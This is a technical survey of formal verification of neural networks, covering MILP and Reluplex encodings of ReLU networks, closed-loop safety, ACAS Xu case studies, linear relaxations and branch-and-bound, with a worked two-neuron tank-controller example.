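# Combining neural network verification, linear programming and the formal verification of systems: existing work and remaining gaps

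## Three fields of verification and the small system used as an example

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a computing system meets a written specification, or finding a case in which it doesn't. Chip makers use it on circuits, and researchers have verified compilers, cryptographic libraries and whole operating system kernels. A proof covers every case in the specification, including those that nobody has tested. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) dates the idea to 1949, when Alan Turing proved that a short program for the factorial function always stops and gives the right number. A year earlier, Turing had described simple learning machines that resemble today's neural networks, but until recently hardly anyone worked on both verification and neural networks.

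Engineers use trained networks inside larger systems, for example as controllers for robots and aircraft, and a proof about such a system has to draw on three fields. Neural network verification bounds what a trained network can output for a given set of inputs. Linear and integer programming solves systems of linear constraints, and many questions about networks reduce to this problem. Systems verification starts from a model of how a whole system moves from one state to the next and proves statements about its behaviour over time. A claim such as "this controller never lets two aircraft collide" involves all three fields, because it concerns a network, which linear constraints can describe, inside a system that runs throughout the flight.

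### A system small enough to check by hand

A neural network is a function that maps one list of real numbers to another. It consists of neurons arranged in successive layers. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the values in the previous layer, adds a constant (its bias) and applies an activation function to the result. In a ReLU network, this function is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive values unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0. The output layer usually has no activation function. Training sets the weights and biases, which verification then treats as fixed.

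Two ReLU neurons are enough for a controller. Consider a tank whose water level x, relative to a target mark, starts somewhere in [−1, 1]. At each step the controller opens a drain and removes the amount

u(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5),

so the next level is x − u(x). Below the mark, where x ≤ 0, both neurons output 0, nothing drains and the level stays where it is. Between 0 and 0.5 only ReLU(x) is positive, so u(x) = x and the next level is exactly 0. From 0.5 upwards u(x) = x − (x − 0.5) = 0.5: the drain has reached its limit, and the next level is x − 0.5. The network, in short, clips x to the interval from 0 to 0.5. Five starting levels give these runs:

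| Start x₀ | u(x₀) | x₁ | u(x₁) | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| −0.4 | 0 | −0.4 | 0 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

The three cases prove where every level goes, whereas a table of samples proves nothing about the levels between them. Levels in [−1, 0] stay the same and fill [−1, 0]. Levels between 0 and 0.5 all go to 0. Levels in [0.5, 1] move down by 0.5 and fill [0, 0.5]. The exact range of the next state is therefore [−1, 0.5]. After a second step the range is [−1, 0], and it does not change after that.

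### What a neural network verifier proves

A neural network verifier takes a network f, a precondition on its inputs and a postcondition on its outputs. *When to Trust AI* (Kwiatkowska and Zhang, 2023) formulates the question as whether f(x) satisfies the postcondition for every x that satisfies the precondition. For the tank controller, "if −1 ≤ x ≤ 1, then 0 ≤ u(x) ≤ 0.5" is a true property of this kind. If 0.5 is replaced by 0.4, the property is false, and x = 0.7 is a counterexample because u(0.7) = 0.5.

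Such properties usually describe only part of correct behaviour. As Albarghouthi points out, nobody can write down mathematically what it means to recognise a cat, so the full correctness that Turing proved for the factorial program is an unrealistic goal for an image classifier. People can still write down conditions that any good classifier should meet, and the most studied of these is robustness. Local robustness requires every input within some small distance ε of a given image to receive the same label as that image.

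An annual competition defines what counts as an answer in neural network verification. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) describes its rules. Each instance consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A tool earns 10 points for correctly reporting that the property holds or for giving a correct counterexample, nothing for answering "unknown" or running out of time, and loses 150 points for a wrong answer. When two tools contradict each other, the one that reports a violation must prove it, since the organisers can check a counterexample by running the network on it. Eleven teams entered, up from eight in the previous edition, which *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) summarises.

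A verifier is *sound* if it never declares a false property proved. It is *complete* if, given enough time, it settles every question of the kind it accepts. A program that always returned "unknown" would be sound but useless. A more realistic incomplete verifier computes a range that is guaranteed to contain every possible output but may be too wide. Suppose u(x) never exceeds 0.5, but the verifier establishes only that it lies in [0, 0.6]. This proves that u(x) ≤ 0.7 but leaves u(x) ≤ 0.5 open. Kwiatkowska and Zhang note that incomplete methods scale better than complete ones. Completeness assumes unlimited time, so a complete verifier can still hit the competition's time limit and score nothing.

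### Linear programs, integer programs and SMT solvers

A linear program (LP) consists of real-valued variables, linear constraints (equations and inequalities), and a linear objective to minimise or maximise. Solving it means finding an assignment that satisfies all the constraints and has the best objective value, or showing that no such assignment exists. For instance, to find the lowest level to which the tank can fall in one step from the region [0.5, 1], we minimise x′ subject to x′ = x − 0.5 and 0.5 ≤ x ≤ 1. The minimum is 0, at x = 0.5. Verification often requires only checking whether any assignment satisfies the constraints, so *An approach to reachability analysis for feed-forward ReLU neural networks* (Lomuscio and Maganti, 2017) begins with the constant 0 as its objective.

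Linear programs are comparatively easy to solve, because polynomial-time algorithms exist for them. *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks* (Ehlers, 2017) notes that the older simplex algorithm is often faster in practice, although its worst case is exponential.

A mixed-integer linear program (MILP) is a linear program in which some of the variables must take whole-number values. Xiang, Musau and colleagues (2018), in *Verification for Machine Learning, Autonomy, and Neural Networks Survey*, note that solving one is NP-hard, which means in practice that every known algorithm can take exponential time on bad instances. A variable restricted to 0 and 1 can switch between two sets of constraints, which is needed to represent the two cases of a ReLU neuron.

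An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver handles choice through logic instead. It takes a formula that joins arithmetic statements with "and", "or" and "not", and returns either values that make the formula true or the result that none exist. An example is the formula "x ≤ 1, and y ≥ 2, and either y = 0 or y = x". One part of the solver, a SAT solver, picks an option from the "or", and another part checks whether the arithmetic then has a solution. The option y = 0 contradicts y ≥ 2, and y = x would make x at least 2, which contradicts x ≤ 1, so the formula is unsatisfiable.

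Verifiers normally give such a solver a description of a counterexample, which combines the precondition, the behaviour of the network, and the negation of the postcondition. If the solver returns "unsatisfiable", no counterexample exists and the property holds.

### Behaviour over time

Systems verification works on a *transition system*, which has a set of states, a set of initial states, and a relation that gives the possible next states of each state. In the tank example, the states are the real numbers, the initial states are those in [−1, 1], and the only next state of x is x − u(x). A path is a sequence of states in which each state is followed by one of its possible next states. Verification aims to prove that every path from an initial state satisfies the specification, or to find one that violates it. In model checking, an algorithm does this automatically on a suitable model of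 the system.

Specifications of this kind refer to time and can be written in temporal logic. "Always p" means that p holds in every state of a path, and "eventually p" means that p holds in at least one. For the tank, "always x ≤ 1" is true, and "eventually x ≤ 0" is also true because the level reaches 0 or below within two steps from any start. "Eventually x = 0" is false because a tank that starts at −0.4 stays at that level. The operators can be combined, so "eventually always x ≤ 0" means that from some moment on the level remains at or below 0. Linear temporal logic (LTL) consists of formulas like these about a single path, and signal temporal logic (STL) adds real-valued signals and deadlines, as in "x ≤ 0 within two steps".

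When a state can have several successors, we must also specify whether a property should hold *on some path* or *on all paths* from that state. Suppose the drain can jam at any step, so that the next level is either x − u(x) or x. From x = 0.3, the level eventually satisfies x ≤ 0 on some path, for instance the one where the drain works straight away, but not on all paths, since the drain could stay jammed forever. "On some path" and "on all paths" are the path quantifiers of computation tree logic (CTL), a branching-time logic. In the original tank, where the drain never jams, exactly one path starts from each state, so the two quantifiers agree.

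Bounded model checking searches for a violation within a fixed number of steps, k. It makes k + 1 copies of the state variables, from x₀ to x_k, and requires that x₀ is an initial state, that each later copy follows from the one before, and that some copy is a bad state. A solver then looks for values that meet these conditions. Any it finds describe a path to the bad state. If there are none, the system is safe for k steps, but it may still fail at step k + 1. In the tank, the search for a path with x₁ ≥ 0.4 succeeds with x₀ = 0.9, and the search for one with x₂ ≥ 0.4 fails. Solving for all the copies together can take a long time. Scheibler, Winterer and colleagues (2015), in *Towards Verification of Artificial Neural Networks*, applied the method to a neural controller that balances a pole on a moving cart, in steps of 20 milliseconds. Their direct translation needed 660 seconds to settle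 a simple property over three steps, or 0.06 seconds of motion, and exceeded the 900-second limit at four steps. They then built the network and the physics into the solver as special operations, and the same property took 75 seconds over 500 steps. Even so, they concluded that only very basic safety properties were feasible.

An inductive invariant can prove safety with no limit on time. It is a set of states that contains all the initial states and that no step of the system leaves. Every path therefore stays in the set, so if the set contains no bad state, the system is always safe. For the tank, [−1, 1] is an inductive invariant because the next-state range [−1, 0.5] lies inside it. Checking one step therefore proves "always −1 ≤ x ≤ 1". The hard part is finding the set. For example, the level is never exactly 1.2. The set of all levels other than 1.2 contains the initial states, but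 it is not an inductive invariant, because one step leads from 1.7 to 1.2. No path from an initial state reaches 1.7, but the one-step check has to cover every state in the set. Proving the property requires a smaller set, such as [−1, 1].

### Open-loop properties and closed-loop systems

Nearly all the properties in the network competition are *open-loop* properties, which state that one evaluation of a network maps inputs from a given set to outputs in a given set. The specification language of earlier editions could not express a property that applies the same network twice, according to Ladner and colleagues. In 2026 the organisers introduced a version that can. A *closed-loop* system consists of a network and its environment (which control engineers call the plant), each repeatedly acting on the other. *Closing the Loop* (2026) gives a formal definition that includes the initial states,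 the equations of motion, the admissible perturbations, the network controller, a time step, a number of steps T, a goal set, and the unsafe states at each step. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) notes that "neural network control system" and "neural feedback loop" are other names for much the same thing.

An open-loop proof does not establish that the closed loop is safe. If the tank's controller is connected to an inlet instead of a drain, the next level is x + u(x). The network is unchanged, so the proof that 0 ≤ u(x) ≤ 0.5 on [−1, 1] still holds. But a level of 0.1 rises to 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 and then 1.3, which is outside the safe range.

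Real networks have also been proved to have open-loop properties and then found unsafe in closed loop. ACAS Xu advises an unmanned aircraft how to avoid another one: turn left or right, weakly or strongly, or do nothing. An early prototype used 45 ReLU networks, each with 300 neurons, to choose among these five advisories. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved several open-loop properties of these networks, including that the advice is always to do nothing when the other aircraft is far enough away. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, then studied the closed loop. In their model, a state is unsafe if the aircraft are less than 500 feet apart horizontally and have no time left before they lose vertical separation. In the initial states, the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart. Bak and Tran searched backwards from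 the unsafe states in a version of the system that rounds the aircraft's positions, headings and speeds before computing the networks' inputs. They made the rounding finer until they found collisions that also occur in the original system.

Their assumptions also favoured the system: perfect sensors, instant compliance with each advisory, and an intruder that flies in a straight line. The earlier proofs did not cover how the aircraft responds to a turn command or what the networks advise a second later, so none of this refutes them.

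### Why the fields can meet at all

A ReLU network is piecewise linear. Each neuron outputs its weighted sum z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. Once every neuron's case is fixed, the network is a linear function (plus a constant) on the region of inputs where those cases apply, and a question about that region is a linear program. The tank controller has three such regions, the ones that gave the next-state range above. Larger networks can have up to 2ⁿ regions for n neurons, and most of the difficulty of the subject comes from this number.

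The step of a system is often piecewise linear too. The tank's next level, x − u(x), is linear in x and the network's output, so the whole step is piecewise linear, and so is any fixed number of steps in a row. The copies of the step in bounded model checking, and the one-step check for an inductive invariant, then become linear constraints with switches, which MILP and SMT solvers accept. Control engineers already work this way. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) lists a series of papers that write a closed-loop question as one system of constraints and pass it to an SMT solver or, for piecewise-linear networks, to a MILP solver.

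Some systems are harder to express as linear constraints. In Bak and Tran's ACAS Xu model, the aircraft's motion during one second is linear once the turn command is fixed. But the networks take distances and angles as inputs, and computing these from the aircraft's positions requires square roots and arctangents, which no finite set of linear constraints can reproduce exactly.

The size of the networks that early tools could verify depended largely on the activation function. In 2010 Pulina and Tacchella, in *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks*, presented what was, to their knowledge, the first formal verification of a function obtained by machine learning. Their network had three hidden neurons and predicted one coordinate of a robot arm's tip from the angles of its six joints. They wanted to prove that its predictions stayed within 0.35 metres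 of the centre, but could prove only a bound of 0.575 metres. The neurons used the logistic function, a smooth curve that the tool had to enclose in small boxes, and making the boxes a hundred times finer raised one solving time from 0.13 seconds to about 27 hours. The pole-balancing controller of Scheibler and colleagues also used smooth functions, and Ehlers reports that it was already a challenge to verify with 26 nodes. Tools could handle larger networks when the neurons were ReLUs. In 2017 Katz and colleagues put the previous limit of dedicated tools at 10 to 20 hidden nodes in a single layer, and verified the ACAS Xu networks with 300, although they also proved the problem NP-complete. In the same year Ehlers covered max-pooling neurons, which output the largest of their inputs and are common in image recognition, and Lomuscio and Maganti used a mixed-integer formulation to handle more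 than 500 ReLU neurons.

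## Writing one network exactly as linear constraints: Reluplex and mixed-integer programs

A neuron that computes y = ReLU(z) is either active, with z ≥ 0 and y = z, or inactive, with z ≤ 0 and y = 0. Linear constraints on z and y alone cannot express this choice, because if two points satisfy them, so does their midpoint. The points (z, y) = (−1, 0) and (1, 1) both lie on the graph of ReLU, but their midpoint (0, 0.5) does not. Mixed-integer programming encodes the choice by adding a binary variable for each neuron. Reluplex instead changes the solving algorithm so that it handles ReLU constraints directly.

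### One binary variable per neuron

Suppose we know that z lies between a lower bound l < 0 and an upper bound u > 0, and let d be a variable that can only be 0 or 1. Four constraints then describe the neuron exactly:

- y ≥ z
- y ≥ 0
- y ≤ z − l(1 − d)
- y ≤ u·d

If d = 1, the constraint y ≤ z − l(1 − d) becomes y ≤ z. Together with y ≥ z, this gives y = z, and y ≥ 0 then requires z ≥ 0. The constraint y ≤ u·d becomes y ≤ u, which already holds because z ≤ u. If d = 0, y ≤ u·d becomes y ≤ 0. Together with y ≥ 0, this gives y = 0, and y ≥ z then requires z ≤ 0. The other constraint becomes y ≤ z − l, which already holds because z ≥ l.

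Modellers call this a big-M encoding, where M is a constant large enough to switch a constraint off. Here the constants are −l and u. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, prove this version correct and point out when it needs no binary variable. If l ≥ 0, the neuron is always active, so the constraint y = z is enough. If u ≤ 0, it is always inactive, so y = 0 is enough.

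The tank controller from the previous section drains ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5) when the level is x. Can it ever drain 0.6? Since u now stands for a bound, we write v for the drained amount. The weighted sum of neuron 1 is x, which lies in [−1, 1], and that of neuron 2 is x − 0.5, which lies in [−1.5, 0.5]. The whole query is:

- Input: −1 ≤ x ≤ 1
- Neuron 1: y₁ ≥ x, y₁ ≥ 0, y₁ ≤ x + (1 − d₁), y₁ ≤ d₁
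- Neuron 2: y₂ ≥ x − 0.5, y₂ ≥ 0, y₂ ≤ x − 0.5 + 1.5(1 − d₂), y₂ ≤ 0.5d₂
- Output: v = y₁ − y₂, v ≥ 0.6

The problem has only two binary variables, so we can check every case by hand. We first leave out the constraint v ≥ 0.6 to see how large v can get.

| d₁ | d₂ | What the constraints force | Largest v |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | x ≤ 0, y₁ = 0, y₂ = 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 ≤ x ≤ 0.5, y₁ = x, y₂ = 0 | 0.5 |
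| 1 | 1 | 0.5 ≤ x ≤ 1, y₁ = x, y₂ = x − 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | x ≤ 0 and x ≥ 0.5, a contradiction | none |

No case allows v ≥ 0.6, so the MILP has no solution, and this proves that the controller never drains 0.6.

### Why the bounds have to be tight

Any l and u that enclose z give a correct encoding, but loose bounds make it slow to solve. A MILP solver usually starts with a relaxation, discussed in the next section, that lets d take any value between 0 and 1. It tries d = 0 and d = 1 separately only if the relaxation doesn't give an answer. For example, when z = 0 the true output is 0, but at d = 0.5 the constraints allow y to be as high as 0.5 with bounds of −1 and 1, and as high as 50 with bounds of −100 and 100. With the looser bounds, the relaxation rules out almost nothing until the solver fixes d at 0 or 1.

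The simplest way to find bounds is interval arithmetic, which passes ranges through the network one layer at a time. In the tank controller, y₁ lies in [0, 1] and y₂ in [0, 0.5], so interval arithmetic puts v = y₁ − y₂ in [−0.5, 1]. The true range is [0, 0.5]. Interval arithmetic ignores that both neurons depend on the same x, and in a deep network the resulting errors build up from layer to layer. Solving a linear program for each bound gives tighter results but takes longer. Tjeng and colleagues therefore start with interval arithmetic and use linear programs only for neurons whose case is still undecided.

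They measured how much time this care saves on a classifier of handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. For each test image, the task was to decide whether changing every pixel by at most 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, could change the label. The full method took 3.52 seconds per image on average. When they replaced l and u by −M and M, with M the larger of −l and u, the average rose to 4,598 seconds, even though this M was the smallest symmetric bound that fitted each neuron. Most of that time went into computing bounds, but the final solve also slowed down, from 0.08 to 133 seconds.

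The number of neurons was a poor guide to difficulty. That classifier has 4,804 ReLUs, but close to a given image only about 121 of them could be in either case. A network with the same architecture but different training had 546 undecided neurons and took 136 seconds per image. On a network with 107,496 ReLUs, trained on the colour images of the CIFAR-10 dataset, the solver hit its time limit for only 0.31% of the images. So many neurons are settled in advance because all these queries cover small regions around single images.

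The four constraints are as tight as possible when the range of z is all we know. But z is a weighted sum of earlier values, which are also bounded, and further constraints can use those bounds. *Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks* (Anderson, Huchette and colleagues, 2018) derives strictly stronger formulations this way and reports substantially shorter solving times on image classifiers.

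### A pole-balancing controller as a mixed-integer program

Lomuscio and Maganti used the same kind of encoding, with one large constant M in place of −l and u and with the binary variable reversed, so that 1 means inactive. They also proved a theorem about any set I of inputs and set O of outputs that are each described by finitely many linear constraints. The network can produce an output in O from some input in I exactly when the constraints for I, for every layer and for O have a common solution. If such an input exists, running the network on it and recording the value of every neuron gives a solution. Conversely, if there is a solution, the constraints of each layer force its remaining values to be the ones the network computes from its input values.

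The theorem assumes that M is "sufficiently large". If a neuron can take a value beyond M, the constraints exclude some of the network's real behaviour, so the absence of a solution proves nothing about the network. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, note that a suitable constant is guaranteed to exist only if the query bounds every input.

The resulting problem contains binary variables, so it is a mixed-integer linear program, and the polynomial-time algorithms for linear programs don't apply to it. Lomuscio and Maganti nevertheless call it a linear program and write that they use only linear programming.

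Their main example was a controller that balances a pole on a moving cart. The network takes the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and angular velocity as inputs, has three hidden layers of 16 ReLU neurons, and outputs one score for pushing the cart right and one for pushing it left. Each specification requires the score for pushing right to exceed the other by some margin in every state of a given set, and the solver searches that set for a state that violates this requirement.

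| States | Required lead | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Cart centred and still, pole leaning 5° to the right and still | 100 | Holds |
| Cart within 0.5 of the centre, pole leaning 4° to 5° to the right, both nearly still | 100 | Holds |
| Cart at −2 or further left (the track ends at −2.4), pole leaning 1.5° to 2° to the right | 10 | Holds |
| Cart at −2 or further left, pole anywhere from 2° right to 1° left | 10 | Counterexample |

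The specification with a lean of exactly 5° concerns a single state, so running the network once would also check it. The others cover infinitely many states. In the counterexample, the cart is at −2 and moving left while the pole leans very slightly to the right. Lomuscio and Maganti conclude that the controller pushes the wrong way there. The constraints alone establish only that "push right" does not lead by 10, which is a slightly weaker claim. All four specifications are open-loop properties, and none implies that the pole stays up.

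The solver answered each of these queries within a few hundredths of a second. For a two-link pendulum controller with hidden layers of 64 and 168 neurons, the times ranged from about half a second to 47 seconds, depending on the query. The program with the most binary variables, 526, came from a text classifier and took 40 seconds. For that test, Lomuscio and Maganti fixed all but 50 of the 1,000 inputs and asked for an output they already knew was reachable. The solver therefore had to find only one solution, which can be much easier than proving that none exists.

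### Reluplex: repair first, split later

Katz and colleagues started from the simplex algorithm, the standard method for linear programs. Simplex keeps a value for every variable so that all the equations hold, though some values may lie outside their bounds. It moves such a variable back within its bounds and adjusts others to keep the equations true. It stops when all variables are within their bounds, or when one is outside and no other variable can be adjusted to compensate, which proves that there is no solution.

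Reluplex gives each neuron two separate variables, z for its weighted sum and y for its output, and for a time allows y to differ from max(0, z). It then works as follows:

1. Use ordinary simplex steps to bring every variable within its bounds.
2. Pick a neuron whose pair is wrong and change z or y to match the other. If this pushes some variable out of bounds, return to step 1.
3. If the same neuron has already needed several repairs, split the problem into one case with z ≥ 0 and one with z ≤ 0. Katz and colleagues found by experiment that five repairs was a good threshold.

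The tank controller shows both a quick success and the need for splits. Suppose we ask whether v can be at least 0.4, and start from x = 0.

| Step | x = z₁ | y₁ | z₂ | y₂ | v | What is still wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 | v is below 0.4 |
| Raise v, and y₁ with it | 0 | 0.4 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.4 | y₁ should be ReLU(0) = 0 |
| Raise z₁ to match y₁ | 0.4 | 0.4 | −0.1 | 0 | 0.4 | nothing |

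Two adjustments give the answer x = 0.4, and Reluplex never has to guess which neurons are active.

If we ask for v ≥ 0.6 instead, the same steps lead to x = 0.6, where z₂ = 0.1 but y₂ is still 0. Raising y₂ to 0.1 forces y₁ up to 0.7, because v = y₁ − y₂ has to stay at 0.6. Neuron 1 now violates its ReLU constraint, since z₁ is still 0.6. Raising z₁ to 0.7 fixes this but moves z₂ to 0.2, so neuron 2 violates its constraint again. Each repair breaks the other neuron until Reluplex splits on whether neuron 1 is active. If it is inactive, v is at most 0. If it is active, a split on neuron 2 shows that v is at most 0.5 in both cases, so there is no solution.

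Reluplex also derives tighter bounds from the equations as it runs, and these can show whether a neuron is active or inactive without a split. Katz and colleagues often found that splitting on about 10% of the neurons was enough to determine the rest. When the bounds contradict each other, the solver identifies which split caused the conflict and can undo several nested splits at once.

### What Reluplex proved about ACAS Xu

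The 45 ACAS Xu networks were candidates to replace a lookup table of more than two gigabytes, whose size was a concern for certified aircraft hardware. The networks together take up less than three megabytes. Katz and colleagues first gave several solvers eight simple queries on two of these networks, with a limit of four hours per query. All eight queries were satisfiable. Reluplex solved each within 93 seconds. The SMT solvers Yices and MathSat solved two each, and CVC4 and Z3 solved none. Gurobi, a commercial MILP solver, solved three in about a second each and timed out on the rest.

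They then tested ten properties that matter for the aircraft. For example, if the intruder is close and directly ahead, the networks must not advise doing nothing. Two properties of this kind applied to 42 networks, and Reluplex proved both on all of them. Another property limits the score for doing nothing when the intruder is distant and much slower. Reluplex proved it for 41 of the 45 networks, in about 110 hours of computation, and timed out on the other four. It also timed out, with no result, on the property that a network never advises a strong turn when vertical separation is large. That property covers nearly the whole input space.

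Reluplex also found real counterexamples. One network was supposed either to repeat its previous advice, "weak left", or to advise doing nothing, and Reluplex found an input where it did neither. Simulations had already revealed this discrepancy with the lookup table, Reluplex confirmed it, and the developers planned to retrain the network. Another property, that doing nothing is never the worst-scored option when the intruder is distant and slow, failed on 35 networks. The developers accepted this because the networks have a strong bias towards repeating their previous advice. A counterexample shows only that a network violates its specification, and in this case the developers decided that the specification was too strict.

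### Why no method is fast on every network

Katz and colleagues proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether a ReLU network has an input that meets given linear constraints and whose output meets others. A problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has a certificate that can be checked in polynomial time. It is NP-complete if every problem in NP can also be translated into it efficiently. Every known algorithm for the ReLU problem, as for MILPs, can take exponential time on some instances.

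The hardness proof turns a 3-SAT formula into a network. The formula is a list of clauses, each joining three true-or-false variables or their negations with "or", and 3-SAT asks whether some assignment satisfies every clause. With 1 for true and 0 for false, 1 − x computes "not x", and 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂ − x₃) is 1 if at least one of the three inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. The network adds up the results for all n clauses, so it outputs n exactly when every clause is true. Deciding whether some assignment makes the network output n therefore solves 3-SAT.

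But a network's inputs are real numbers, so the proof needs a way to restrict them to 0 and 1. Katz and colleagues added a small piece of network meant to accept only values very close to 0 or 1. Sälzer and Lange showed that it accepts every value between 0 and 1. Sälzer and Lange replaced it with ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) − ½, which equals 0 only at x = 0 and x = 1.

They also found a gap in the argument that the problem is in NP, so both halves of the proof needed repair, although the theorem is correct. Katz and colleagues used the input itself as the certificate, without showing that it can always be written with a reasonable number of digits. Sälzer and Lange instead used a list of which neurons are active and which are inactive. Fixing these states leaves a linear program, which can be solved in polynomial time. This also gives the missing limit on the number of digits.

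The new certificate contains the same information as the binary variables in the MILP encoding. It also shows that the difficulty comes from the number of ReLUs. If that number has a fixed limit, the problem can be solved in polynomial time however many inputs there are. Sälzer and Lange showed that the problem is NP-hard even for networks with a single hidden layer and a single output.

### How the two routes compare, and what replaced them

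The published speed comparisons seem to contradict each other. Reluplex easily beat Gurobi on ACAS Xu, but Tjeng and colleagues report that their MILP method was 100 to 1,000 times as fast as Reluplex at finding the smallest change that makes a network misread a digit. The encodings explain much of this. Katz and colleagues gave Gurobi a "very large" M for every neuron, which severely slows a MILP solver, so their test gives little evidence of how Gurobi performs with a careful encoding. Tjeng and colleagues took the running times for Reluplex from another paper, which weakens their comparison too. The tasks also differed, since several ACAS Xu properties cover wide input regions in which far fewer neurons can be fixed as active or inactive before the search.

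A general MILP solver has a highly developed linear programming engine and can optimise as well as answer yes-or-no queries, so it can compute the smallest harmful change directly. Reluplex has to narrow that change down through a series of yes-or-no queries. However, the MILP user has to supply good bounds on the hidden neurons' weighted sums, while Reluplex needs no M and can start without these bounds. As part of an SMT solver, Reluplex can also handle ReLU constraints inside larger logical formulas.

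Its successor, Marabou, now draws on both approaches. *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that began as a new implementation of Reluplex but now uses a different procedure, DeepSoI, by default. DeepSoI adds up how far all the neurons are from satisfying their ReLU constraints and searches for values that bring this total to 0. If it has to split, it chooses the neuron that affects the total most. Marabou can also pass the whole problem to Gurobi as a MILP. Wu and colleagues included this option because each solver can do well on problems where the other does poorly.

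Marabou came second in the 2023 network verification competition but is not among the seven tools that Kaulen and colleagues ranked in 2025. Work on the Reluplex line continues, however, with *Conv-Reluplex* (2026), a framework for convolutional networks, which are common in image recognition. The 2025 winner, α,β-CROWN, computes bounds on graphics processors and splits cases only where those bounds are too weak. For smaller networks it still uses a mixed-integer formulation with tight bounds. The runner-up, NeuralSAT, follows the architecture of an SMT solver and uses Gurobi for its linear programs. The competition's benchmarks still included the ACAS Xu networks, which took Reluplex days of computation, along with an image classifier with 138 million parameters.

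## Dropping the integers: linear relaxations and branch-and-bound

If each neuron's binary variable d can take any value between 0 and 1, the MILP becomes a linear program. Its solutions include every behaviour of the network, plus some that the network can't produce. Most current verifiers start from this looser problem and tighten it only as far as needed to verify the property.

### The triangle relaxation

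Take an undecided neuron y = ReLU(z) with l ≤ z ≤ u, where l < 0 < u. Two of its four constraints, y ≥ 0 and y ≥ z, don't contain d. The other two are y ≤ u·d and y ≤ z − l(1 − d). Raising d loosens the first of these and tightens the second, so y can be largest where the two limits are equal, at d = (z − l)/(u − l). Substituting this value removes d and leaves three constraints:

- y ≥ 0
- y ≥ z
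- y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

The last constraint is the straight line from (l, 0) to (u, u). The constraints enclose a triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u), and the graph of ReLU forms two of its sides. Liao, Genest and colleagues (2025), in *Solution-aware vs global ReLU selection*, call the equivalence between the relaxed MILP and this triangle a folklore result and prove it in much the same way. The triangle is the smallest convex set that contains the graph between l and u, so no linear constraint on z and y alone can tighten it.

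In the tank controller, which drains v = y₁ − y₂, the triangles are:

- Neuron 1: y₁ ≥ 0, y₁ ≥ x, y₁ ≤ (x + 1)/2
- Neuron 2: y₂ ≥ 0, y₂ ≥ x − 0.5, y₂ ≤ (x + 1)/4

To make v as large as possible, the linear program sets y₁ to its upper limit and y₂ to its lower limit. This gives v = (x + 1)/2 − max(0, x − 0.5), which rises until x = 0.5 and then falls. The maximum is 0.75, whereas the real controller never drains more than 0.5. The linear program therefore doesn't prove that the controller never drains 0.6, although this is true. Its full range for v is [−0.25, 0.75], halfway between the [−0.5, 1] of interval arithmetic and the true [0, 0.5].

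### Splitting a neuron to close the gap

Splitting on the sign of x is enough to finish the proof. If x ≤ 0, neuron 1 outputs 0, and since y₂ is never negative, v is at most 0. If x ≥ 0, then y₁ = x, so v is at most x − max(0, x − 0.5), which never exceeds 0.5. Both bounds are below 0.6. Neuron 2 stays relaxed throughout, so the proof needs only two cases instead of the four in the exact encoding.

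*Branch-and-bound* repeats this step. The verifier computes a bound for each open case and closes the case if the bound settles the property. Otherwise it picks an undecided neuron and splits the case in two. At worst, it splits every undecided neuron. No triangles are then left, so the linear programs are exact and the method is complete.

The choice of neuron matters. Suppose we split the tank controller on neuron 2 instead, at x = 0.5. If we keep the old triangle for neuron 1, the bound is still 0.75 in both halves. To improve it, we also have to recompute the range of neuron 1 in each half. For x ≤ 0.5 that range shrinks to [−1, 0.5], the upper line becomes (x + 1)/3, and the bound drops to 0.5. For x ≥ 0.5 neuron 1 is always active, and the bound is again 0.5. *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes two common rules for choosing the neuron. BaBSR quickly estimates how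 much each split would improve the bound and picks the neuron with the highest estimate. FSB picks the best few candidates by a similar estimate, then computes real bounds for them before deciding.

Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues (2018) argued in *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* that SMT and MILP verifiers are both forms of branch-and-bound. In the two routes of the previous section, a MILP solver branches on d, Reluplex branches on neurons that it can't repair, and both use linear programming to rule cases out. In this view, a verifier has three replaceable parts: a rule for splitting cases, a rule for choosing the next case, and a method for computing bounds. Much of the later progress came from replacing the method for computing bounds.

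### Bound propagation and the dual problem

Proving that the relaxed controller never drains more than 0.75 takes no solver. Add up three of the constraints with the right weights:

- 1 × (y₁ ≤ (x + 1)/2)
- ½ × (−y₂ ≤ 0)
- ½ × (−y₂ ≤ 0.5 − x)

The terms in x cancel, and the sum is v ≤ 0.75. Every linear program has a *dual*, a second linear program whose unknowns are weights like these. Any weights that meet the dual's constraints give a valid bound, and the best ones give the same bound as the original program. A verifier can therefore skip the search for the best weights and use reasonably good ones that it can compute quickly.

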